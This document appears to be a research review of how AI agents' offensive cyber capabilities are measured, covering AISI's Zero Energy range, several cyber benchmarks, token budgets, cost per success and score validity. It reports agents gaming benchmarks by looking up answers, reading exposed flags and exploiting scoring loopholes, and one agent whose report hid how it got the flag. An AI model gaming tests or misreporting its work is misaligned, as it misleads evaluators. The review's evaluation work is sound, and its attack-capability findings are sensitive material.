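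The network had several other defences. Staff accounts used single sign-on, and administrators had a dedicated workstation, which made their passwords harder to steal from ordinary machines. The network signed or encrypted its internal traffic to make it harder for an intruder to read or alter. The machines ran endpoint protection, software that detects and blocks malicious programs.

The agent had to use an attacking computer connected to the network to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research forest. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that the system stores instead of the password. An intruder with this hash could in principle read and change the research department's confidential documents, according to TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore*. The test ended when the agent had the hash, so it did not show whether the models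 could then have stolen data or damaged systems.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and it succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The 12 successes are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time.

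GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and its longest nearly 59 hours, so the model did not simply repeat one efficient attack. When an attempt failed, it proposed an explanation, designed an experiment to test it, and changed its approach. It also wrote its own tools and repaired existing ones. The work drew on cryptography, operating system internals and network protocol analysis. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and considers it a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. That is plausible, although the earlier ranges had planted routes and may have given models little reason to do research.

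Besides having no security team, the simulated network lacked Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets even from someone who controls the machine. AISI had switched it off because it worked poorly with the software that simulated the network. Attackers often collect such secrets to move between machines, so switching the feature off may have helped the models considerably.

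The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, but this probably helped less, at least for GPT-6 Astra. The models had no internet access, and GPT-6 Astra's training data ended before June, so it would have had to discover any newly published flaws itself.

Zero Energy also differs from most companies' networks in other ways. It is small, runs entirely on the company's own machines, and has no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Some of these differences make an attack harder, because an intruder in a real company can often deceive an employee or exploit a forgotten server. The NCSC has suggested that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

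### What the router error changes

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI's conclusion that the models can "autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened enterprise network with no known attack path". The misconfigured router affects several parts of this claim.

The faulty router let the agent forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network. The agent could then contact internal services directly from its starting machine, including the domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts and hold their password hashes. The models therefore skipped a stage AISI had intended to test, which was taking over an outward-facing machine.

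The error also means that "hardened" describes the network's design better than the network the models attacked. A company that had separated its internal systems properly would have been a harder target. The reviewers found no complete attack path, but they also failed to notice the router, so they could have overlooked other weaknesses. Their review is good evidence that nobody planted a route, but weaker evidence that every route was difficult.

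Much of the claim still holds, because the models could contact servers but had no passwords to log in to them. They had to get past the protections on the internal services and obtain the administrator's hash without instructions. The comparison between models probably holds too. AISI describes the extra access as part of the range's starting position, so GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

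AISI treats the router access as a head start. This is the more cautious choice, though one could argue that the models deserve credit for the router too, since real networks contain configuration errors and exploiting them is part of an attacker's work. The fault was present throughout, so the 23 successes are repeated attacks on one network with a convenient weakness, and they don't measure how many other networks the models could enter.

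Infosecurity Magazine also writes that the test showed that the Astra models are far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but AISI tested only the three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, so nobody knows how Mythos Preview would have done on it. Completing a harder range than the one Mythos Preview completed in April is indirect evidence at best.

Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and test models from two starting positions, outside and inside the network. If a model succeeds from the inside but fails from the outside, the difference will measure how much protection the boundary provides.

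### Testing the way in

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark, already tests breaking in separately from what an intruder does afterwards. It evaluates agents on 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, and on 8 simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The web applications represent the first stage of an attack, in which the intruder looks for a way in from the internet. The simulated networks represent *post-exploitation*, in which an intruder with a foothold extends control to other machines.

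In the hardest version of the web task, the agent receives only the address of an application. It must find the application's pages, including hidden ones, and exploit as many flaws as it can. The flaws include both real ones and artificial ones added to real applications. In the hardest version of the post-exploitation task, the agent receives only the address of an entry point. Some of the networks include antivirus software or honeypots, decoy systems that alert a defender when an intruder touches them.

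GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, scored highest of the six systems Liu and colleagues tested. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks. When the researchers gave it more concrete hints, such as the locations and types of the web flaws, the scores rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. Finding the flaws was therefore much of the difficulty on the web tasks, but GPT-5.5 still failed about two-thirds of them with the hints.

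The web score measures the share of the applications' flaws that the agent exploits, but a real attacker may need only one flaw per application, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that entry is the harder stage. The applications contain an average of about seven flaws each, so a score of 16.1% corresponds to slightly more than one per application. GPT-5.5 would get into nearly every application if those successes were spread evenly and each gave the attacker a foothold, but far fewer if most came from a few weak applications or from flaws that reveal data without giving control. The overall percentage doesn't show how the successes were distributed or how many gave a foothold.

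GPT-5.5's 31.7% on post-exploitation and its 3 completions in 10 on The Last Ones measure different things, although the figures are close. Liu and colleagues give the size of their benchmark as 266, the sum of the 110 web flaws and the 156 internal machines, which suggests that they count each machine as a separate task. If so, the post-exploitation score is a form of partial credit, closer to AISI's step counts than to its completion rates. An agent could earn 31.7% by taking over about a third of the machines on every network without taking over any network completely.

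The agents missed hidden pages, gave different results on repeated runs, stopped partway through long attacks and triggered honeypots. But they also modified their attacks to get past defensive software and found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program. Liu and colleagues conclude that the systems could not yet reliably conduct whole attacks. That conclusion was reasonable for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI has since released stronger models, and the Zero Energy results make it doubtful that the conclusion still holds for post-exploitation.

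Anyone can download the tasks and the software that runs them, so other researchers can repeat the test on newer models, which they cannot do with The Last Ones.

### Real products with no planted flaw

Irregular has two private suites of long tasks, and in September 2026 it used both to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage attack scenarios in which a model must plan, adapt and recover from intermediate failures. Irregular reports average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Since its average was only 59%, Astra often failed at scenarios it was capable of solving, so unreliability limited it more than any missing skill did.

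The other suite, FrontierCyber, uses real products. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, these include phones, routers, databases and widely used software libraries, with their normal defences wherever the test equipment can support them. The products contain no planted flaws, and the agent gets no hint about where to look.

Each challenge has a fixed *environment* (the system under attack), *objective* (the result the agent must achieve, such as reading a protected file) and *configuration* (the agent's starting position, tools, information and budget). In one challenge, the agent controls a phone app with no special permissions and must copy a file from the phone's downloads folder. Irregular hides a flag that the agent can obtain only by achieving the objective, so scoring is as clear as it is for a capture-the-flag puzzle.

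Irregular also places markers that reveal partial progress. A phone's web browser should not be able to detect which other apps are installed, so the testers install an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a way around the restriction, even if it never reaches the objective. Experts then review the unfinished attacks. The markers and reviews provide some of the information that step counts give on a range with a planned route.

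GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Astra's successes included several zero-days. On a modern phone, it found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. It also found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. The testers had disabled the browser's sandbox, which confines such code, so under ordinary settings an attacker would need another exploit to escape it. Some challenges deliberately use old versions of software with known flaws, so not all 86 solutions are zero-days.

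### Do the difficulty ratings work?

Designers who plant a flaw know roughly how hard it is to exploit, but Irregular doesn't have this knowledge, so it predicts each challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it. It bases the prediction on features such as the programming language, how thoroughly other people have searched the code, the strength of the defences and the probable number of steps. It then sorts the challenges into four difficulty bands. If the predictions are right, models should do worse as the predicted difficulty rises.

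| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

The difficulty ratings did not predict where Sol would succeed. Its success rate was nearly the same in all three bands. It was slightly higher on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, but differences of one to three percentage points amount to only a few challenges and are best treated as chance. Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on the others, but it also did better on Hard than on Medium. The ratings therefore have some value for Astra, the stronger model, but neither model's results support the distinction between Medium and Hard.

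The Elite band is more consistent with the predictions, but it can't contain many challenges. If each percentage is the share of a band's challenges that the model solved, Sol solved at most about 17% of the challenges outside Elite. Sol would need about 200 of those challenges to reach 34 solutions, which leaves at most roughly 30 for Elite, allowing for rounding. If Elite had ten challenges no harder than the Hard ones, Astra would have less than a 1% chance of failing them all. With only three, the chance would be 23%. The failure to solve any Elite challenge is therefore convincing evidence that they are harder only if the band has more than a handful.

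The predictions may be poor partly because nobody knows whether a given product contains a usable flaw. A challenge is impossible if the program has no flaw that leads to the objective, even if the program is small and little-studied and so looks like an easy target. The highest achievable score is unknown for the same reason, so Astra's 38% could be close to the maximum or far below it. Ratings for phones have another source of error, because Irregular rates the most similar piece of software and then multiplies that rating by factors for the device, the objective and the point of access.

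Irregular expects some ratings to be wrong, so it adjusts them after the runs by examining how the models succeeded, and it recommends judging a model by the whole suite rather than by single challenges. Adjustment should improve the ratings, but it also makes the ratings partly dependent on the models they are supposed to measure. If testers move a challenge to an easier band because several models solved it, success in that band no longer independently confirms the rating. Testing the adjusted ratings on new models would avoid this problem.

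Both models attempted the same challenges, so the comparison of 34 with 86 doesn't depend on the bands. It is good evidence that Astra was better at attacking real products. However, the test is private, so outsiders can't inspect it, and Irregular ran it in collaboration with OpenAI.

Using real products also makes it harder to track progress over time. Manufacturers fix flaws, which makes a challenge harder, and researchers publish them, which makes an unpatched version easier. Irregular freezes the suite in dated snapshots, but warns that a June run and a September run on the same snapshot are not comparable, since the challenges may have become easier in between. To measure a trend, evaluators must therefore retest old models alongside each new one, which is possible only while developers keep the old models available.

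## Setting the budget and costing one success

Retesting an old model alongside a new one is a fair comparison only if the evaluator also controls each model's token budget. Even on the same target, the results of an agent limited to 2 million tokens are not directly comparable with those of an agent allowed 50 million.

*Beyond Success Rate* shows how much the budget can affect scores on a single benchmark. The researchers ran several models on 39 Cybench tasks, most of them with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. They then rescored the same runs, counting an attempt as failed if it had spent more than $0.80. Because both scores come from the same runs, chance variation between runs can't explain the difference.

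| Model | Score at $0.80 | Score at full budget | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

Claude Opus 4.8 trails DeepSeek v4 Flash by about 20 points at the lower budget and 12 at the higher one. GPT-5.5 gained little from the higher budget because it solved most tasks for less than $0.80. A fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, scored 43.9% at both budgets because its original limit was $0.75, so the records don't show how it would have done with more. The agents also weren't told about any limit. An agent told it had only $0.80 might try its quickest ideas first and do better than these figures suggest.

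Some published results don't include a budget. Irregular, for example, states neither a token budget nor a number of attempts for GPT-6 Astra's score on CyScenarioBench. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still informative if both models had the same limits. But readers can't tell whether a longer run would have let Astra solve the one scenario it never solved.

### Models that can use more tokens

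Until late 2025, evaluators lost little by setting low budget limits. Longer runs mostly just cost more, because models lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that this changed with models released since November 2025. *Inference* means running a trained model, and *inference scaling* means getting better results by spending more on it.

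AISI and Irregular each tested models released through November 2025 on some of their private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Older models also benefited, but less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

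AISI's success rates rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget. If *s(B)* is the success rate with a budget of *B* tokens, then

s(B) ≈ a + b × log₂ B

Each doubling of the budget adds the same *b* percentage points, so each additional point takes more tokens than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might score 30% with 50 million. It gains 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, or about 650 million tokens. The formula must eventually fail because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

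*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern on AISI's two ranges, with no levelling off up to 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and, unlike building a better scaffold, required no particular technical skill from the operator. This matters for judging risk because anyone who can pay can raise a spending limit.

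Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones with 10 million tokens. A 59% gain from a tenfold increase in spending would add about 5.8 steps, bringing it to about 15.6. At the lower budget, 18 months of new models had added about eight steps, so better models contributed more than the extra spending would. The two effects also reinforce each other, since AISI found that recent models benefit most from higher token limits.

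AISI says its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. It also notes that results from METR, a non-profit that tests models on software tasks, suggest the gains may not continue for all software engineering.

A larger budget may not help with all security work. *Beyond Success Rate* also tested models on 31 questions about recorded intrusions, which the agents answered mainly by searching logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made about 500 more tool calls. The researchers suggest that extra money helps an agent recover from false starts on a puzzle, but in an investigation often pays for more searches after the agent has missed the crucial evidence. Their explanation is plausible, but the test was small. The 95% interval for the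 change runs from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

### Low caps and high caps

AISI uses low and high token caps for different purposes. To track progress over time, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple scaffold, so that old and new models work under the same conditions. The low cap also keeps the tasks difficult enough for AISI to calculate a time horizon, which it can't do without the cap because the best models succeed too often. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved one of the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt without the cap, but not on every attempt with it.

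A fixed token cap makes results comparable, but newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low cap understates their ability more than that of older models. Progress therefore probably looks slower than it would with a higher cap.

A high cap is better for finding out what a determined attacker could achieve, and single runs remain affordable. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns ranged from under $1 on average for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. Testing becomes expensive when runs are repeated. At $10 a run, a suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost $10,000 per model.

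A low token cap can understate every model's ability and still lead to a correct comparison between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched open-weight models with closed models of similar ability, using 70 tasks and five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each. The matches stayed the same when AISI used 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks.

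It also matters whether the cap is set in tokens or dollars. AISI reports that a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An equal token cap therefore allows about 71 times as much spending on Opus as on DeepSeek. A dollar cap is better for comparing what attackers could buy, but the number of tokens it covers changes whenever a developer changes its prices, so a token cap is better for comparing models across years.

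### What the scaffold changes

A large budget helps only if the scaffold lets the model use it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and the record of a long attack eventually exceeds it. AISI therefore used a *compaction* tool, which let models keep track of more of their history within that window, and Irregular did something similar. The model usually rereads its record at every turn, which uses up much of a large budget. Rereading a 100,000-token record over 500 turns would use 50 million tokens.

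Scaffolds can also make a large difference on much shorter runs. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on real flaws for which organisations had paid rewards. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, o3 found a flaw in 12.5% of the detection tasks and repaired 90% of the flaws described to it. In a simpler agent modelled on Cybench's, it found none and repaired 35%. The detection tasks cost about $123 with Codex CLI and $368 with the simpler agent.

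The two versions differed in their limits as well as their scaffolds. The simpler agent could make at most 50 model calls, with at most 8,192 tokens in and out, while Codex had no limits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet built working exploits for 67.5% of the flaws when it ran in the simpler agent, compared with 57.5% in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for reading and editing files help with repairs but may add needless complexity to an attack.

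The scaffold also makes inference scaling harder to interpret. AISI couldn't determine how much of the gain from larger budgets came from the models rather than the scaffold. But newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so the models must account for at least part of the gain.

### Repeated attempts

Evaluators can also spend more by letting a model try again. If it has a 30% chance of solving a task and its attempts are independent, all ten of ten attempts fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Therefore

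pass@10 = 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

An evaluator could truthfully report a success rate of either 30% or 97% for the same model. A user can expect 30% from one run, while 97% is closer to what an attacker could achieve by retrying without being stopped.

The calculation requires the success rate on a particular task, not an average over many. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest averages 30%, but its pass@10 is only about 50%.

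Attempts on the same task often fail for the same reason, because the model, prompt and scaffold are the same each time. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a study with the security company Wiz, includes a challenge in which the agents could succeed only by searching public code repositories for leaked passwords. No agent did this in any run, so further attempts would probably have failed too. In another challenge, the agents had to guess the name of an exposed folder, using lists of likely names they wrote themselves. They failed whenever the list lacked the right name, but repetition helped because the lists differed between runs.

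One attempt can also change the conditions for the next. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on a different model's earlier progress in the target system. Evaluators can prevent this by restoring the target after each run, but attackers can't restore a real target. An earlier attempt may help them by leaving access they can use, or hurt them by alerting the defenders.

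Whether to run one long attempt or several short ones depends on why the short ones fail. In AISI's example, the success rate is 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, so one long attempt uses as many tokens as 25 short ones. If each short attempt had an independent 5% chance of solving any given task, 25 short attempts would solve 72% of tasks (1 − 0.95²⁵), far more than the single long attempt. But if the 5% consisted of a few easy tasks that the model always solves, the other 24 attempts would add nothing. The models AISI tested solved some tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, which suggests that retrying is sometimes a poor substitute for a longer run. Evaluators therefore need repeated long attempts to find a model's limit.

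### The cost of one success

Cost per success combines the price of a run with its reliability. If an attempt costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so

cost per success = c / p

If each attempt costs $2 and succeeds 30% of the time, one success costs $6.67 on average, though an unlucky attacker pays more. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, an attacker must budget for nine attempts, or $18.

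Failed runs can make up much of *c*, because they often continue until they reach the limit. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on FrontierCyber cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. This suggests that Astra works more efficiently when it succeeds, but the comparison omits failed runs, so it doesn't give the cost per success. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra had no failures, so its cost per success was its average cost per run. The published $168 is a median, however, and a few very long runs could make the average higher.

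GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, so its cost per success there is undefined, but evaluators can still calculate a minimum. If ten attempts at $2 each all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 26%, using a 95% confidence limit, so the cost per success would be at least $7.70. After 100 failures, the minimum would be $68. As a rule of thumb, the minimum is about a third of the money already spent. Evaluators can't calculate a maximum from failures alone, because the task may be impossible for the model.

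Refusals can make these figures misleading. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its Cybench attempts before using any tools. The attempts cost $1.64, and because its safeguards blocked them, the result doesn't measure its skill. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and succeeded in the other 11. It had the lowest listed cost per solved challenge, $0.42, because refusing costs almost nothing. In a later test, after the researchers' account had passed an OpenAI verification check, Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%.

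The other listed costs were $1.16 for GPT-5.5, $1.45 for DeepSeek v4 Flash and $3.18 for Claude Opus 4.8. These appear to be about three times what the formula gives. The calculation seems to divide the spending on all three rounds of testing by the number of tasks solved in an average round. Opus 4.8 cost $94.58 in total, which is more than the roughly $82 that a single round of 39 tasks at $2.10 each could have cost. Dividing by all the successful attempts instead gives about $0.39, $0.48 and $1.06, which leaves the models in the same order.

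Additional successes also became more expensive for DeepSeek v4 Flash. If the spending is read the same way, its 89 successes with the $0.80 limit cost about $0.34 each, and the full budget added 12 more for $18.45, or about $1.50 each.

Cost per success is high when the token cap is very low, because almost every run fails. It falls as the cap rises, then increases again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already taken a wrong turn. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. AISI proposes setting the cap where cost per success is lowest, which it suggests can maximise the capability estimate without overspending.

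The lowest cost per success is a good estimate of how cheaply an attacker could get results, but it doesn't measure everything the model can do. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved more tasks with the full budget, though each success cost more. An attacker who wants access to one valuable target may pay that higher price, so evaluators who want to find a model's limit have to keep raising the budget after the cost per success starts to rise.

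### What the bill leaves out

These costs cover little besides the fees for using the model. Irregular notes that its figures omit the cost of developing an agent, adapting it to a target and paying any people involved. *Beyond Success Rate* leaves out the cost of servers, storage and analysts' time reviewing results. Benchmarks also normally contain only targets with a flaw to find, so their figures exclude the money attackers waste on targets they can't break into.

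A fuller estimate, for an attacker who makes one attempt on each target, would be

full cost per success = F / N + (c + h) / (p × q)

Here *F* is the cost of building the scaffold, and *N* is the number of successes that share that cost. *h* is the other costs of each attempt, such as servers and human checking, and *q* is the share of targets with a usable flaw.

Suppose an attempt costs $2 in model use and succeeds 40% of the time on a vulnerable target. Dividing the cost by the success rate gives $5 per success. If only one target in 20 is vulnerable, the cost per success rises to $100. Adding $10 of human checking per attempt raises it to $600, and a $20,000 scaffold shared among 100 successes brings it to $800. These inputs are invented, but in cases like this one, model use is a small part of the total.

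Human checking matters most when success is hard to recognise. Irregular found that agents without a flag to recover reported more false positives and exaggerated minor findings. An attacker who only wants to read a particular file can check automatically whether the agent has obtained it. A company searching its own code for unknown flaws usually has to pay someone to examine each report, so leaving out the cost of human checking tends to understate defenders' costs more than attackers'.

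### Comparing costs with rewards

Many organisations run *bug bounty* programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. These payments give a market price to compare with an agent's costs. Zhang and colleagues collected 40 bounties worth between $10 and $30,485 from 25 open-source systems. They tested eight agents on finding flaws without a description, exploiting flaws that had been described to them, and repairing flaws. Each agent had up to three attempts per task.

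The table shows the results for finding flaws. Spending includes failed attempts, and the costs for the Codex and Claude Code agents are estimates from billing records.

| Agent | Spending | Successes out of 40 | Cost per success | Value of bounties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | $123 | 5 | $25 | $3,720 |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | $70 | 2 | $35 | $2,400 |
| Simple agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | $66 | 1 | $66 | $1,080 |
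| Claude Code | $185 | 2 | $93 | $1,350 |
| Simple agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $203 | 2 | $101 | $1,025 |
| Simple agent with DeepSeek-R1 | $115 | 1 | $115 | $125 |
| Simple agent with o3 | $368 | 0 | undefined | $0 |
| Simple agent with GPT-4.1 | $44 | 0 | undefined | $0 |

Six of the eight agents would have earned more than they spent. Together they spent $1,175 and found flaws worth $9,700 in bounties, or $5,825 if flaws found by several agents are counted only once. The agents spent $624 on repairs and completed work worth $69,508, or $14,794 with each bounty counted once.

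These results are weak evidence that an agent could have made a living from bounties. Every system contained at least one flaw that someone had already been paid to report, whereas a real bounty hunter would also search systems with no such flaw. The totals also depend on very few successes. DeepSeek-R1's profit of less than $10 came from a single bounty. The repair figures assume the organisations would have accepted the patches. Zhang and colleagues put no value on exploits, so the results don't show what a criminal could earn. The models date from early 2025, so the costs are out of date.

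Telling the agents the general category of the flaw nearly doubled the value of their discoveries, to $18,705. Since there are fewer than 1,000 such categories, Zhang and colleagues suggest that this resembles a way to turn extra computation into more discoveries. But their agents received the correct category each time, and a bounty hunter would also have to pay for attempts with the wrong ones. Codex with o3 spent $98 in this setting and earned $6,630. If attempts with wrong categories cost the same and earned nothing, it would break even at about 68 categories per target, so trying all of them would have lost money.

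Irregular and Wiz made a similar comparison with later models. They built ten websites with flaws modelled on real incidents, and an experienced human tester confirmed that all ten were solvable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same nine. The cost per success was below $1 for six and between $1 and $10 for the other three. The models solved those three in 30% to 60% of runs, at around $2 per run. Dividing the cost per run by the success rate gives $3.33 to $6.67 per success. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*, the company's own account of the study, gives the same results.

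For seven of the nine solved challenges, the study lists a bounty for the original flaw, ranging from $2,000 to $27,500. Comparing these bounties with the agents' cost of a few dollars exaggerates the agents' advantage. The original finders searched live systems with no guarantee that a flaw existed. The agents had that guarantee, and finding the flag confirmed that they had succeeded. The study also lists no cost for the unsolved challenge, so an average over the other nine would leave out the money spent on it.

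Costs rose when the researchers withdrew some of this help. They pointed the agents at the domain that hosted all the challenges, without specifying a target, and asked them to find whatever they could. The agents no longer solved all nine challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still between $1 and $10. They jumped between websites and seldom followed a promising lead far enough. Searching the open internet would probably raise costs even more, because this domain contained unusually many flaws.

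The researchers also tried an agent on a real incident, in which an intruder had entered a company's system through an unknown route. The agent received a few folder names from an initial scan and spent an hour attacking those folders, using its tools about 500 times without success. A human investigator then scanned for a much longer list of names and within about five minutes found an exposed management page that still had its default password. This is a single case with a model from 2025, but a bigger budget might not have prevented the expensive failure, since the agent never looked beyond the folders it had received.

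## Checking that a score is valid

Cost per success depends on counting successes correctly. If a third of an agent's successes came from looking up the answers, each genuine success cost 50% more than the calculated figure. A score can also be too low, for example if the model refused the work or the evaluator tested an early version of the model. Both kinds of error usually show up in the run records, but not in the published percentage.

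### Did the agent solve the task as intended?

A correct flag shows that the agent obtained it, but not how. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* examined *traces*, the records of every command an agent ran and its output. The study covered 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 puzzles from four benchmarks, including Cybench. After removing 47 unusable runs, the researchers found a valid flag in 1,056 of the remaining 1,388.

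Two AI judges, a Claude model and a GPT model, looked for the first step that genuinely exploited the target. A success counted as *execution-backed* if the flag came from the target after that step. Humans reviewed the 127 cases where the flag appeared only in the agent's reasoning. The table uses the Claude judge's results.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited the target | 770 | 72.9% |
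| Worked it out by reasoning, as a human confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Read it where the environment exposed it, with no exploit | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered it from training or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Guessed it, found it leaked in the run's own text, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Counting only the first row lowers the overall success rate from 76% to 55%. That is probably too strict, because reasoning out a flag can be a fair way to solve a cryptography or reverse-engineering puzzle. Including the second row gives 64%. The study reports that individual models' scores fell by 17.4 to 22.6%, which matches its counts only if these are percentage points.

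The unsupported share (all rows below the second) ranged from 8.6% on the CTFTiny benchmark to 31.0% on Cybench. The judges' labels are fairly reliable. Security researchers rechecked 92 cases without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with the judges on 93.5% of the genuine solutions and 86.7% of the cases in which a flag appeared without an exploit.

There was no quick way to find the suspect cases. A keyword search of the command that first produced the flag marked 28.2% of the execution-backed successes and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was almost useless for telling them apart. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a lucky find in another, depending on what the agent did before it.

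*Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar's audit for the security company ProjectDiscovery, found that half of all successes on a set of 54 web targets departed from the intended path. Some of these agents found a different but genuine exploit, which is evidence of skill, though not the skill the designer had in mind. Others did nothing difficult, because six of the challenges returned the flag without any exploitation, one of them in response to an ordinary purchase request. In another run, the agent's attack on a database was already working when it found an exposed password and used that to get the flag instead. Its final report described a normal solution and didn't mention the password.

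Scoring programs can have loopholes too. Hamin and Edelman reviewed old test records for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. In 4.8% of the records from CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, the agent had succeeded by crashing the server with a generic flood of data instead of exploiting the intended flaw. CAISI found that several models had used the same loopholes on the same few tasks, a pattern that suggests a fault in the task.

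### Had the model seen the answer?

A model may have read a solution during training, or it may find one online during the test. New tasks prevent the first problem but not necessarily the second, since competitors often publish solutions soon after a contest.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web search tools and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. With no rule against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks. The rate was only 26.1% after excluding passes where the model searched for a published solution or looked for the flag in the test's own files. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks and cheated on eight of them.

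The 26.1% probably understates what the models could do, because a model that looks up an answer may also be able to work it out. The researchers repeated the test with an instruction to solve the tasks legitimately. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks in the first test, 8 of them cleanly, and 20 with the instruction, all cleanly. Across the models, the share of clean passes rose to about 36%. Cheating therefore seems to have raised the average score by about 5 or 6 percentage points, rather than the 15 suggested by the first test. A sterner warning reduced cheating further, but eight models still passed at least one task by cheating.

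CAISI found successful cheating in only 0.3% of its Cybench records, compared with 15% of attempts (78 of 506) in the first test by Kouremetis and colleagues. CAISI's models were older, and its figure is a lower bound that counts only solutions found online. Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that other evaluators' prompts may already discourage cheating. A cheating rate measured in one set-up is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another.

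In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested both ways an agent can get a known answer. On a public collection of puzzles from 2017 to 2023, giving an agent web search raised its success rate from 12.59% to 24.07%. The records contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source. One agent installed a public software package that contained the benchmark's answers. Some of the improvement may still be legitimate, since human players also search the web for techniques.

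The researchers entered agents in five live competitions in 2025 to test models on unpublished puzzles. The agents solved 6.3% of the live puzzles and 14.4% of the old ones. The difference may be partly because the models had memorized solutions to the old puzzles, but the live puzzles may also have been harder. OpenAI's comparison of old and new browser flaws in ExploitBench has the same weakness.

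An older model can help show whether a recent model scores lower on a newer set of tasks because those tasks are harder or because it remembers the old ones. If the older model's training ended before either set became public and it scores 10 points lower on the newer set, the newer tasks are probably harder by about that much. If a recent model that could have seen the old set scores 25 points lower on the new one, memory could account for roughly the remaining 15 points. This works only if the older model can solve a reasonable number of tasks in both sets.

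Lee and colleagues also told agents not to use any prior knowledge of the puzzles. Successes fell from 49 to 35 in 360 attempts. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because the drop could be due to chance and a model may not be able to distinguish what it remembers from what it has worked out.

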